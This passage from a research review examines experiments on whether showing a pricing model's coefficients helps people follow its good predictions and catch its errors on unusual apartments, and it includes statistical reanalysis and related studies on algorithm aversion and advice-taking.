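One group saw a sparse linear model, shown as a chart of its weights. A second saw a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a reader can look up how much any value contributes to the price. The third saw COGAM, a hybrid that keeps the most useful curves, replaces others with single weights and drops the rest. Participants studied the display and tried to reproduce parts of it from memory. Then they saw it again and answered questions about how much the predicted price would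 change if a feature went from one value to another.

The GAM took longest to read and was the hardest to reproduce from memory, but it led to the most accurate answers about changes in price, followed by COGAM and then the sparse linear model. Readers can compare a curve's height at two points, whereas using a weight requires them to multiply. One participant complained that the weights "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

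A model can therefore be easy to remember but hard to use. The memory results are more relevant to the apartment pilot, in which people made their first estimates without seeing the coefficients. The questions about price changes are closer to the main experiments, in which the coefficients stayed on the screen. However, Abdul and colleagues gave each group a different model as well as a different chart, so differences between their groups are harder to attribute to one cause than differences between CLEAR-2 and BB-2.

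In a later study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves, using 144 plots in total. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. A designer could use this count to estimate how demanding a curve will be, and so to choose between two equally accurate models. But the ratings don't measure whether people read the curves correctly, and the plots had no labels showing what the curves represented.

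### Predicting an answer without knowing whether it is right

A newer experiment, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), tests people's understanding of systems that make recommendations to groups, and treats simulation and error detection as separate skills. It reports that participants were most accurate at detecting errors and found questions about hypothetical changes hard. But the error questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four, so guessing was more likely to succeed on the error questions. Participants spent an average of 37 to 40 seconds on each error-detection task, 48 to 59 seconds on each simulation task and more than 110 seconds on each hypothetical change. Adding an explanation in text or as a graph made little difference to these times.

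Lage and colleagues asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, so one that followed from a bad rule would not count as an error. They leave it to future research to connect success on such tasks with finding a system's mistakes.

The same gap exists in the apartment experiments, because simulation error doesn't depend on the actual price. Two of the ordinary test apartments had two bedrooms and one bathroom each, and measured 1,240 and 1,250 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $1,330,000 and $1,340,000, and participants saw $1.3 million for both. Someone who did the arithmetic perfectly would have predicted the model's answer almost exactly each time. But the first apartment sold for $999,000 and the second for $1,550,000. The other facts on the screen were also similar, so even someone who understood the formula perfectly could not have told from them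 that one prediction was far too high and the other far too low.

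## Whether people follow good predictions more closely

A person who is usually less accurate than the model, and can't tell whether its price is too high or too low, does best to follow it every time.

People are often reluctant to rely on algorithms even when they are accurate, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians. The algorithms predicted better in 64 studies, about equally well in another 64 and worse in only eight, yet few clinicians used algorithms. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), the causes include a wish for control, doubts that an algorithm can handle special circumstances and a low tolerance for its mistakes. Another common complaint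 is that nobody can see how the algorithm reached its answer, which a transparent model should resolve.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that the CLEAR-2 group would follow the model more closely than the BB-8 group. The table shows each group's average deviation from the model and average prediction error for the ten ordinary apartments.

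| Group | Deviation, Experiment 1 | Deviation, Experiment 2 | Prediction error, Experiment 1 | Prediction error, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $155,000 | $14,000 | $233,000 | $22,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $164,000 | $16,000 | $248,000 | $26,000 |
| BB-2 | $144,000 | $14,000 | $232,000 | $23,000 |
| BB-8 | $151,000 | $14,000 | $234,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | $31,000 |

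Neither experiment supported the hypothesis. In Experiment 1, the CLEAR-2 group deviated slightly more than the BB-8 group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Experiment 2 had a similar result (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.63).

People's errors depended far more on whether they had a model than on how it was displayed. In Experiment 1, the four groups with a model were off by an average of $232,000 to $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001). The largest difference between two displays was $16,000, or about 1% of the average selling price. The CLEAR-8 group had the largest errors in both experiments, but only by a small amount.

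All four groups would have done better by copying the model. Someone who entered the price on the screen every time would have been off by about $165,000 on average, a little less than the error of the model's exact predictions, because rounding happened to bring most of them closer to the truth. Copying the model would have cut the average error by $166,000, but participants achieved only a little over half of that reduction.

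People's stated confidence was a poor guide to how closely they followed the model. In Experiment 1, the CLEAR-2 group's average confidence in the model's predictions was 0.25 points higher on the five-point scale than the BB-8 group's (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), but their estimates were no closer to the model's. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference in confidence was much smaller in Experiment 2, where it could easily have been chance (p = 0.30). Still, designers who test a display by asking users how much they trust it may not learn how closely those users will follow it.

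### What the null result rules out

The researchers planned Experiment 1 to detect differences in deviation of $50,000 or more, but the results were more precise than that. The published averages and test statistics imply a standard error of about $7,000 for the difference between two groups. The 95% confidence interval, a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, therefore runs from about $10,000 less deviation in CLEAR-2 than in BB-8 to about $18,000 more.

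If the CLEAR-2 display did make people follow the model more closely, it probably moved their estimates no more than $10,000 closer to the model's predictions. That is about 7% of the average deviation and less than 1% of the average price. Any gain in accuracy would also be small, because moving an estimate by $10,000 can't reduce its error by more than $10,000.

These limits apply to the combined effect of visible coefficients and fewer features, so one could have reduced deviation while the other increased it. In Experiment 1, people who saw the coefficients deviated $11,000 more from the two-feature model's predictions and $13,000 more from the eight-feature model's. Averaged over both models, this effect was statistically significant (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016), though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report it only in an appendix. If anything, then, seeing the coefficients made people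 follow the model slightly less. People deviated about $8,000 less from the two-feature model than from the eight-feature one, but that difference could be due to chance.

In Experiment 2, the difference between clear and black-box displays was in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). Only the CLEAR-8 group stood out, perhaps because the confusing deduction for each room led people to question the longer formula.

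### First estimates and weight of advice

Deviation doesn't show whether people changed their minds. Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, both price apartment 8 at $1.5 million after seeing the model's prediction of $1.7 million. Before seeing it, Ana thought the apartment was worth $1.2 million and Ben thought it was worth $1.5 million. Both deviate by $200,000, but only Ana used the advice.

Experiment 3 therefore added a common measure from research on advice-taking, called weight of advice:

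weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Ana's first estimate was $500,000 away from the model's prediction, and she moved $300,000 closer to it, so her weight of advice is 0.6, while Ben's is 0. Someone who adopts the model's price scores 1, and someone who averages it with their own first estimate scores 0.5.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those answers out. It also gives the same score whether a person moves toward the prediction or away from it by the same amount. If Ana had cut her estimate to $900,000 after seeing the prediction, she would still have scored 0.6.

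The researchers recruited 1,000 new participants, paid each $1.50 and excluded one who reported technical difficulties. Participants practised on three apartments without a model and then estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments. They learned only afterwards that they would get advice and could revise their estimates. They then went through the apartments again, and for each one they saw their first estimate, then the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. They didn't have to guess the prediction beforehand.

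A fifth group saw the same screen as the BB-8 group, except that the label said "Human Expert" instead of "Model". The results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Group | Participants | Weight of advice | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | 202 | 0.64 | $123,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | 200 | 0.64 | $125,000 |
| BB-2 | 202 | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| BB-8 | 198 | 0.60 | $131,000 |
| "Human expert" | 197 | 0.61 | $127,000 |

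CLEAR-2 and BB-8 again did not differ significantly in the planned comparison, either in weight of advice (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.21) or in deviation (t(798) = −0.87, p = 0.38). But averaged over both models, the clear displays raised weight of advice by about 0.065 (F = 10.47, p = 0.001) and reduced deviation by about $12,500 (F = 4.20, p = 0.041). The difference in weight of advice was larger for the two-feature model, at 0.64 with visible coefficients and 0.55 without. Comparing displays of the same model is a better test of visibility than the planned comparison, which also varied the number of features.

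In Experiment 1, people followed good predictions slightly less closely when they could see the model's coefficients; in Experiment 3, they followed them slightly more closely. The planned comparisons make the evidence look more uniform than it is, so "no consistent effect" is a more accurate summary than "no effect".

The reversal may be partly chance, but a difference in procedure could also have contributed. In Experiment 1, participants saw ten of the model's predictions next to actual selling prices before the test began. In Experiment 3, they saw no such comparisons, so a sensible-looking formula may have been their best evidence that the model was good. None of the apartment experiments tested this explanation directly.

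Participants who saw the "human expert" label did not differ detectably from the BB-8 group in weight of advice (p = 0.70) or deviation (p = 0.66). Earlier research by Jennifer Logg had found that people follow advice more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person, if they know nothing about the advice's quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their result differed because participants gained experience with the advice over twelve apartments. However, the procedure they describe did not include actual prices at this stage, so participants could judge the advice only by how plausible it seemed.

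### How much weight the model deserved

The weights in Experiment 3 are high compared with those in earlier research. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which people gave human advice a weight of only 20% to 30%, even when the advisers had more expertise, and another in which they gave algorithmic advice a weight of 34% to 52%. Participants in the apartment experiment probably still gave the model too little weight, though they did not reject it.

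Some arithmetic shows why. Let *r* be the size of a person's typical error divided by the model's, and let *c* be the correlation between their errors. If neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the weight on the model that minimises the average squared error is

best weight = (r² − cr) / (1 + r² − 2cr)

In Experiment 1, people without a model were off by about twice as much as the price on the screen, so *r* is roughly 2. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, *c* is 0 and the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. A person's own estimate should get some weight in this case because its error will sometimes cancel out part of the model's error. If *c* is 0.5, the best weight is 3/3, or 1, so the person should copy the model. Some correlation is likely, since the person and the model use the same facts, which leave out things like a renovated kitchen or a noisy street. The best weight was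 therefore probably between 0.8 and 1, while the group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64.

An average weight of 0.6 could mean that each person moved 60% of the way to the model's prediction every time, or that people copied the model for 60% of the apartments and ignored it for the rest. Copying selectively would be a good strategy if people ignored the model in the right cases, but their prediction errors in the first two experiments suggest that they weren't very good at choosing those cases.

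### When the method looks too simple

Seeing a method might not make people follow it, in part because the method may disappoint them. Haubitz and colleagues became interested in this after building a stock-planning tool for a large equipment manufacturer. The company explained the tool's method to its planners because it expected the explanation to make them follow the recommendations more closely. The planners liked the explanation, but nobody knew whether it had changed what they did.

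The researchers first tried a similar task with a class of business students. When they asked 450 of the students about algorithmic advice, about 95% wanted to know how the algorithm worked. In the experiment, 541 students chose which spare parts to carry without exceeding a weight limit. They all received the same advice from an algorithm that ranked the parts by value relative to weight and picked from the top of the list. For these problems, the advice was always the best possible answer. Students who received no explanation followed the advice in full in about 77% of the rounds, compared with about 69% for students who received one.

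The main experiment tested whether the complexity of the method mattered. Haubitz and colleagues asked 509 Mechanical Turk workers to forecast demand for ten products, each with a chart of past demand over ten periods. Participants made their own forecasts, received advice and could then revise them. More accurate forecasts earned a higher bonus. Everyone received the same numbers as advice, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three accounts of where the numbers came from:

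| What participants learned about the algorithm | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its method | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes the average of the past ten periods | 36.5% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network, with its calculations shown | 55.6% | 107 units |

Explaining the simple average reduced the use of the advice (p < 0.001), and explaining the neural network increased it (p = 0.019). Participants rated their understanding of the average at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the network. Explaining the average did harm because it was the right method for these data, in which demand varied randomly around a fixed level. On its own, the advice had an error of only 66 units.

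Participants who received an explanation also rated whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the task. They gave the advice about 15 percentage points less weight for each point their rating moved towards "too simple", while ratings of "too complex" were not clearly related to the weight they gave it. This fits the idea that the simple method disappointed people. But participants gave these ratings after using the advice, so some may have called the algorithm too simple because they already disagreed with it.

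The CLEAR-2 group did not follow the model much less than the BB-2 group, although it should have if people distrust simple methods. The likely reason is that the BB-2 group also knew the model was simple, because arrows on the screen showed that it used only two of the eight facts. In the forecasting experiment, people without an explanation could imagine any method they liked. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since hiding the coefficients of a model that people already know is simple may have little effect, while revealing that an unexplained algorithm just takes an average can disappoint people.

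Burkart, Robert and Huber, in *Are you sure?*, compared a clear model with a black box more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. They asked 80 people to predict the final grades of five Portuguese school students on a scale from 0 to 20, using facts such as study time and absences. After a first prediction, participants received advice and could revise their answer. The 80 people were split evenly among four kinds of advice:

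- a linear regression that showed which facts raised or lowered the grade
- a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, with no explanation
- the same forest with an explanation of each prediction
- the same forest with explanations of three representative students

Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not make more use of the interpretable model, but this holds only in comparison with the explained forest. Participants moved 59% of the way towards the regression's advice and about 55% of the way towards the forest's advice when it came with either type of explanation. They moved only 42% of the way towards the unexplained forest's advice, and the researchers report that the difference from the regression is significant.

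Even the difference from the plain black box is weak evidence for clear models, because the regression and the forest made different predictions. The researchers told participants that the average error was 4.64 points for the regression and 2.90 for the forest. People with the regression gave their model more weight even though it was less accurate, and their final predictions were less accurate than those of people with the unexplained forest. The statistics are also doubtful, because a difference of the reported size would not normally be significant with only 20 people per group. This suggests that the tests counted each person's five answers as if they came from five different people.

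### Feedback and control

A track record may do more than an explanation to persuade people to follow advice. Ahn and colleagues tested both in two preregistered experiments, with 800 people recruited online through Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Participants predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They saw each pair's ages and races, their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were. They made predictions for twelve couples, the first two for practice, then went through them again with an AI system's predictions.

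In this second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw which facts mattered most to the AI's predictions in general, one saw which mattered most to its prediction about the couple in question, and one saw neither. Within each group, some randomly chosen participants also learned after each final answer whether the couple had wanted to meet again.

Neither type of explanation reliably increased weight of advice. Feedback on outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect. Explanations did not reliably help even people who got no feedback, which is some evidence against the idea that a visible formula can replace a track record. But a list of important facts gives people less to check than a complete formula does.

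Feedback made people follow the AI more without making them much more accurate. Ahn and colleagues attribute this partly to overreactions. Some participants moved past the AI's prediction, and others moved away from it. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first answer was better tended to trust the AI less on later couples, and often went against its advice. People can therefore give the AI's predictions more weight on average even when many of their revisions make their own predictions worse.

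Giving people control over the final answer is another way to reduce algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its predictions, even slightly. Bohlen and colleagues repeated this test with a new task and a transparent model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, time of day and type of day, with advice from a GAM. About half saw the GAM's curves before starting.

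The researchers also varied how much control people had. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and making all 20 predictions alone. A second group faced the same choice but could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles. The rest always saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

Among those who had a choice, the option to adjust raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). The curves made much less difference, as 63.9% chose the model after seeing them and 60.2% chose it without seeing them (p = 0.72). Bohlen and colleagues note that participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. In the apartment experiments, the coefficients stayed on the screen and everyone was free to change the price the model predicted. That freedom may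 already have removed one of the main reasons for resisting the model.

This null result is much less informative than the one for apartments. Only 180 people had a choice to make, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the curves runs from a decrease of about 11 percentage points in the share of people choosing the model to an increase of about 18. The curves could therefore still have a benefit nearly as large as that of letting people adjust the predictions.

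The curves may also have made people's own predictions more accurate. People who saw them had an average error of 108.8 bicycles, compared with 115.9 for those who did not, and they did better at every level of control. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, the curves may have helped partly by teaching people how demand varies with the weather and the time of day, which would help even those who chose to predict alone. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need about 1,289 people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect this small.

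## Whether people correct the model when it is wrong

People usually lost accuracy when they departed from the model's prices on the ordinary apartments. But departing was right for the last two apartments in the test, where the formula's flat $350,000 per bathroom makes its price far too high. In the first two experiments, participants with a clear model priced these two apartments higher than participants with a black box did, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the formula helped people catch such errors.

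### Apartment 12: estimates closer to the inflated price

All four model groups saw the same price for apartment 12, the invented one with three bathrooms, so their estimates are directly comparable.

| Group | Average estimate, Experiment 1 | Average estimate, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| BB-2 | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
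| BB-8 | $1.25 million | $122,000 |
| Model's price | $1.5 million | about $150,000 |

In Experiment 1, visible coefficients raised the average estimate by $120,000 for the two-feature model and by $130,000 for the eight-feature model. In Experiment 2, they raised it by $14,000 for both models. These differences are all between 8% and 10% of the price the model predicted.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people's predictions deviated from the model's. People with a clear model deviated less in both Experiment 1 (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003) and Experiment 2 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The researchers had predicted the direction of the second result. Unfamiliarity with New York prices is unlikely to explain the first result, because the effect in Experiment 2 was at least as large relative to price.

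The published statistics imply that clear displays reduced the average deviation by about $37,000 in Experiment 1, with a 95% confidence interval from $12,000 to $61,000. They raised the average estimate by much more, $125,000. The two figures would be the same if everyone had priced the apartment at or below $1.5 million. They differ because some participants priced it higher, and those estimates add to the deviation just as corrections do.

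A little algebra separates the two directions. Let *up* be the average amount by which a group's estimates exceed the model's price, counting zero for anyone who did not exceed it, and let *down* be the average amount by which they fall short. Then

- average deviation = *up* + *down*
- average estimate − model's price = *up* − *down*

With clear displays, the first quantity was $37,000 lower and the second was $125,000 higher. Solving for the two unknowns shows that people who could see the coefficients took about $81,000 less off the inflated price (*down*) and added about $44,000 more to it (*up*). The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives about $10,000 less taken off and $4,000 more added. Deviation therefore understates the harm on this apartment.

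People who used the black box were not good at catching the error either. Apartment 11 is slightly larger than apartment 12 and sold for $649,000, but even the BB-8 group's average estimate for apartment 12 was nearly twice that. All four model groups also gave higher prices than people who had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which a number that people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it.

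The number of features may also have mattered. People with the two-feature model gave higher estimates than people with the eight-feature model, although the arrows on their screens showed that their model ignored the number of bedrooms. Three bathrooms are odd because of the number of bedrooms, so these people had a good reason to override the model, but they mostly did not act on it. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of visibility. When measured by deviation, the difference could easily be due to chance in Experiment 1 (p = 0.29) and was barely significant in Experiment 2 (p = 0.045).

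### Apartment 11: similar deviations but larger errors

Apartment 11 has a known sale price, so prediction error can be measured as well as deviation, and the two results seem to conflict. In Experiment 1, average deviation differed by about $10,000 between clear and black-box displays, which was not a significant difference (F(1, 994) = 1.38, p = 0.24). But people with a clear model made considerably larger prediction errors (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). Experiment 2 was similar. Deviation did not differ significantly (t(594) = −1.82, p = 0.069), and people with a clear model made larger errors (F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008).

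For example, this could happen if two participants both saw the two-feature model predict a price of $1.2 million, but one thought the apartment sold for $1 million and the other thought it sold for $1.4 million.

| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Deviation from $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Error against $649,000 | $351,000 | $751,000 |

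Both participants deviated equally from the model's prediction, but only the first moved closer to the true value. A group with more people like the second participant can have the same average deviation as another group but a much larger average error.

This must be part of what happened, because the two measures are tied together. If an estimate lies between the sale price *a* and the model's price *m*, its deviation and its error add up to exactly *m* − *a*, which is $551,000 for the two-feature model. Someone who moves $100,000 further from the model then gets $100,000 closer to the truth. In general,

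deviation + prediction error = (*m* − *a*) + 2 × (distance by which the estimate falls outside the range from *a* to *m*)

If clear displays left deviation unchanged and increased error, they must have pushed more estimates outside the range between the sale price and the model's price. The results for apartment 12 suggest that most of these estimates were above the model's price.

The practice apartments may have encouraged this, because the model had underpriced the only two with more than one bathroom. But everyone saw the same practice apartments, so they can explain why some people went above the model's price but not why more people did so when the model was clear.

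The size of the difference in error is harder to establish than its existence. The test statistics suggest that the difference averaged roughly $50,000 or more in Experiment 1, assuming few participants priced the apartment below $649,000.

People with no model made smaller errors on apartment 11 than the four model groups in both Experiment 1 (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (t(745) = −6.41, p < 0.001). People with a black-box model were the next most accurate, followed by people with a clear model. The model's own prediction was the least accurate, so participants who had the model did correct its price to some extent.

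This is almost the reverse of the result for ordinary apartments, where copying the model was best and having no model was worst. A model that improves most estimates will make some others worse unless its users can tell which ones it gets wrong, and seeing the coefficients did not help them tell here.

### Errors that show in the inputs and errors that do not

The two-feature model's largest mistake in the test was underpricing apartment 3 by $560,000. This was one of the ten ordinary apartments rather than either of the unusual ones.

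| | Apartment 3 | Apartment 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 3 | 1 |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 2 |
| Square feet | 1,530 | 750 |
| Days on the market | 15 | 225 |
| Two-feature prediction | $1,970,000 | $1,190,000 |
| Sale price | $2,530,000 | $649,000 |
| Model's error | −$560,000 | +$541,000 |
| Error as a share of the sale price | 22% | 83% |

The two errors are almost the same size in dollars. But nothing in the facts about apartment 3 looks wrong, since two bathrooms are normal for a three-bedroom apartment of that size. Apartment 11 has as many bathrooms in half the space. It had also been on the market for 225 days, longer than any other apartment in the test, which might have made a careful reader wonder whether buyers thought it was worth the asking price.

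The model's error on any apartment has two parts:

error = (model's price − average price of apartments with the same listed facts) + (that average − this apartment's price)

The first part of the error comes from the formula, and it is large for apartments 11 and 12 because of the bathroom term. Someone who knows about homes can notice this from the facts on the screen. The second part comes from features nobody listed, such as a view. People can't detect it from the screen or the coefficients, because neither includes that information.

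The second part can be very large, as it was for the two similar two-bedroom apartments that sold for $999,000 and $1,550,000. Some of the $541,000 error on apartment 11 may therefore have had nothing to do with its bathrooms. Apartment 12 is a clearer case in this respect because it exists only as a list of facts.

When nothing in the inputs suggests an error, participants can only guess whether to depart from the model's prediction. A participant who copied the model's price for apartment 3 could not have avoided the mistake by reading the screen. The experiments therefore test correction only where the inputs contain a warning. Clear models might be expected to help most in these cases, because a reader can trace the warning through the arithmetic to the price. This makes the result more awkward for advocates of clear models than a failure on apartment 3 would have been.

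The experiments provide much less evidence about the broken-leg problem. Rudin argues that a visible formula shows what the model leaves out, but here the arrows showed that to every participant, including those with a black box. The groups differed in whether they could see how much each fact counted, so comparing them cannot show what people gain from learning that the model leaves out a fact.

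### How well deviation measures detection

To correct the model's predicted price for an unusual apartment, a participant has to notice the unusual number of bathrooms, realise that it makes the prediction too high, and decide how much to take off. Deviation measures only the result of these steps. A participant could notice the three bathrooms, conclude that the apartment must be luxurious, and add $200,000. Another could miss them and take 10% off every prediction out of habit.

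Habits of this kind do not explain the results for apartment 12, because random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups. In Experiment 1, people with a clear model strayed from its predictions $37,000 less than others on apartment 12, but slightly more on ordinary apartments. If they had a general tendency to stick closely to clear models, they would have strayed less on ordinary apartments too.

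We also can't tell from the averages how many people caught the error. Suppose that everyone who caught the error on apartment 12 gave $816,000, the formula's price with one bathroom, and everyone else gave $1.5 million. The $125,000 difference between displays would then mean that about 18 fewer people in every hundred caught it when they could see the coefficients. Or nobody may have caught it, and people who could see the coefficients may have lowered the price less than people who couldn't. A designer would want to know which happened, because a warning might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

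The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how participants reached their estimates. They suggest that future studies could interview people, ask them to think aloud, or trace what they look at, and follow them for longer than one short session. Participants did rate their confidence in the model's price for each apartment, which comes closer to measuring whether they noticed a problem, but the researchers compare these ratings only for the ordinary apartments. A drop in confidence on apartment 12 would have been evidence that people had seen something odd, even if they did not know how far to lower the price.

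The choice of apartments also limits the conclusions. The researchers showed everyone the same apartments because a random selection would have added noise and made differences between displays harder to detect. But the main result on deviation therefore comes from hundreds of answers about a single invented apartment.

In Experiment 2, clear displays reduced average deviation by about $6,700 on apartment 12 and $1,800 on apartment 11, which fits the researchers' prediction of a stronger effect on apartment 12. But the apartments differ in more than how odd they look, including the price on the screen and the likely size of the error, and two apartments are too few to establish a trend.

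Showing both unusual apartments last kept the model's mistakes on them from affecting answers about the ordinary ones, but participants may have been too tired by then to read carefully, especially if they had a screen full of coefficients. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked for fatigue and found that participants got better at guessing the model's predictions as the test went on. This makes general exhaustion unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that participants still noticed odd facts, because people can get quicker at using a familiar formula while paying less attention to what goes into it.

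One advantage of this order is that it resembles ordinary use. People who rely on a good model usually see many reasonable predictions before a terrible one. The results apply best to people in that position, and less well to those who have just seen the model fail or been told to look for mistakes.

### No difference in Experiment 3

Experiment 3 used the same unusual apartments, but participants priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw the model. This time, clear displays made no detectable difference to deviation on apartment 11 (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.85).

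For apartment 12, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a clear display on deviation runs from about $29,000 less to about $24,000 more. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a moderate effect, since it found a difference of about $43,000 between the two-feature and eight-feature displays (F = 10.26, p = 0.001). That difference is close to the $37,000 effect of visibility in Experiment 1.

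It is less certain that Experiment 3 contradicts Experiment 1. Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but the estimates differ by about $34,000, a little under two standard errors, which could plausibly be due to chance. Experiment 3 differs more clearly from Experiment 2, by about three standard errors once Experiment 2's prices are multiplied by ten to match. Together, the three experiments suggest that the effect shrank when people made their own estimates first, but they do not show that it disappeared.

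Another reason for caution about the null result is that the tests for Experiment 3 used absolute deviation. In Experiment 1, that measure showed no effect on apartment 11 even though people with a clear model made much larger errors. A similar upward shift could have gone undetected in Experiment 3. The researchers designed Experiment 4 to find out why the results had changed.

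## Why visible coefficients may hide an odd case

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people corrected the model's price for apartment 12 less when they could see the coefficients. One is information overload, where the extra numbers distract people from odd facts about the apartment. The other is anchoring, where people who have just worked out the model's inflated price have that high number in mind when choosing their own. Both could have affected Experiments 1 and 2, and the procedure of Experiment 3 would have weakened both.

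### Overload and anchoring

The researchers use "information overload" narrowly to mean visual detail that affects which items on a display people attend to, not the strain of holding things in working memory. Every participant's screen listed three bathrooms for apartment 12. People with the black box had little to read besides the eight facts about the apartment. The CLEAR-2 screen also showed two coefficients and the fixed adjustment, which competed with those facts for attention, and the CLEAR-8 screen had six more coefficients.

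Anchoring depends on the guess that participants made before they saw the model's prediction. This guess stayed on the screen next to the prediction while they chose their final price. Someone in CLEAR-2 who followed the formula would have guessed about $1.5 million, the same as the model's prediction. Someone with a black box might have guessed $1 million, and this lower number would have pulled their final estimate down. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that people with a black box did guess lower for the unusual apartments.

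In Experiment 3, participants did not guess the model's prediction. They saw it alongside their own first estimate of the price, made before they knew there would be a model. Random assignment should have made these estimates similar across groups, so people with a clear model no longer had a higher anchor. All participants had also already looked at the apartment's features once without coefficients to distract them. Anyone who noticed the three bathrooms then would have had their own lower estimate on the screen later.

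Either mechanism could therefore explain why the effect did not appear in Experiment 3. The new procedure changed both the anchor and the first look, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

Some results from the first two experiments don't fit well with the anchoring explanation. Visible coefficients made only the two-feature model easier to predict, so anchoring on an accurate guess should have raised estimates mainly for that model. But in both experiments, visible coefficients raised the average estimate for apartment 12 about as much with eight features as with two.

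This objection is not decisive, because the study measured how well people predicted the model using ordinary apartments. A CLEAR-8 participant who gave up after the bathroom term would still have started from $1,050,000 for apartment 12. Comparing each group's guesses for that apartment would be a better test.

### Experiment 4

The fourth experiment removed the guess and tested whether pointing out the odd apartments would help. The researchers recruited 800 new people through Mechanical Turk and paid each $1. All used the two-feature model, because the number of features had seemed to have little effect on correction.

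The experiment had four groups of 195 to 202 people. Two groups saw the coefficients and two did not. One group of each kind also saw a red message on the unusual apartments. The message said that the apartment's combination of features was unusual and, in the preprint's wording, told people to consider this when making their prediction.

Participants practised on five apartments and then priced eight more. Of those eight, the first five were ordinary, and the seventh was an ordinary one-bedroom apartment. The sixth and eighth were the two odd ones, in random order: apartment 12 and a second invented apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

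The formula prices the smaller odd apartment at $1,050,000 + $350,000 − $260,000 = $1,140,000, or $1.1 million after rounding. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $440,000.

For each apartment, participants saw the model's prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own price. The model's price could act as an anchor, but every group saw the same price. The measure of correction was the signed difference, the participant's price minus the model's.

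| Apartment | Message | Average, clear model | Average, black box | Gap | Test of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft | no | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $110,000 | t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 |
| 726 sq ft | yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | about zero | t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 |
| 350 sq ft | no | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $110,000 | t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001 |
| 350 sq ft | yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | $50,000 | t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101 |

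In Experiment 4, people with the clear model again corrected less when they didn't see the message. The gap on apartment 12 was $110,000, close to the $120,000 for the same apartment and model in Experiment 1. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people guessing the model's price first. But the $110,000 gap has a margin of error of about $60,000 either way, so anchoring on the guess may still have added to the effect in the earlier experiments.

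The result also makes fatigue a less likely explanation, because this test was a third shorter than the earlier ones and about half of the participants saw apartment 12 sixth instead of twelfth.

The message lowered estimates for both apartment 12 (t(791) = −4.72, p < 0.001) and the smaller apartment (t(795) = −5.00, p < 0.001). With the clear model, the average estimate fell by $160,000 for apartment 12 and $140,000 for the smaller one. The message also helped people with the black box, whose average estimates fell by $50,000 and $80,000.

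Three bathrooms in 350 square feet are much stranger than three in 726, but without the message, neither group took more off the displayed price of the stranger apartment. People with the clear model took about $70,000 off each price, and people with the black box took about $180,000 off each. This fits poorly with the idea that correction depends on noticing how strange an apartment is. People may have reacted only to the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms, which was the same in both apartments.

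### Did the message narrow the gap?

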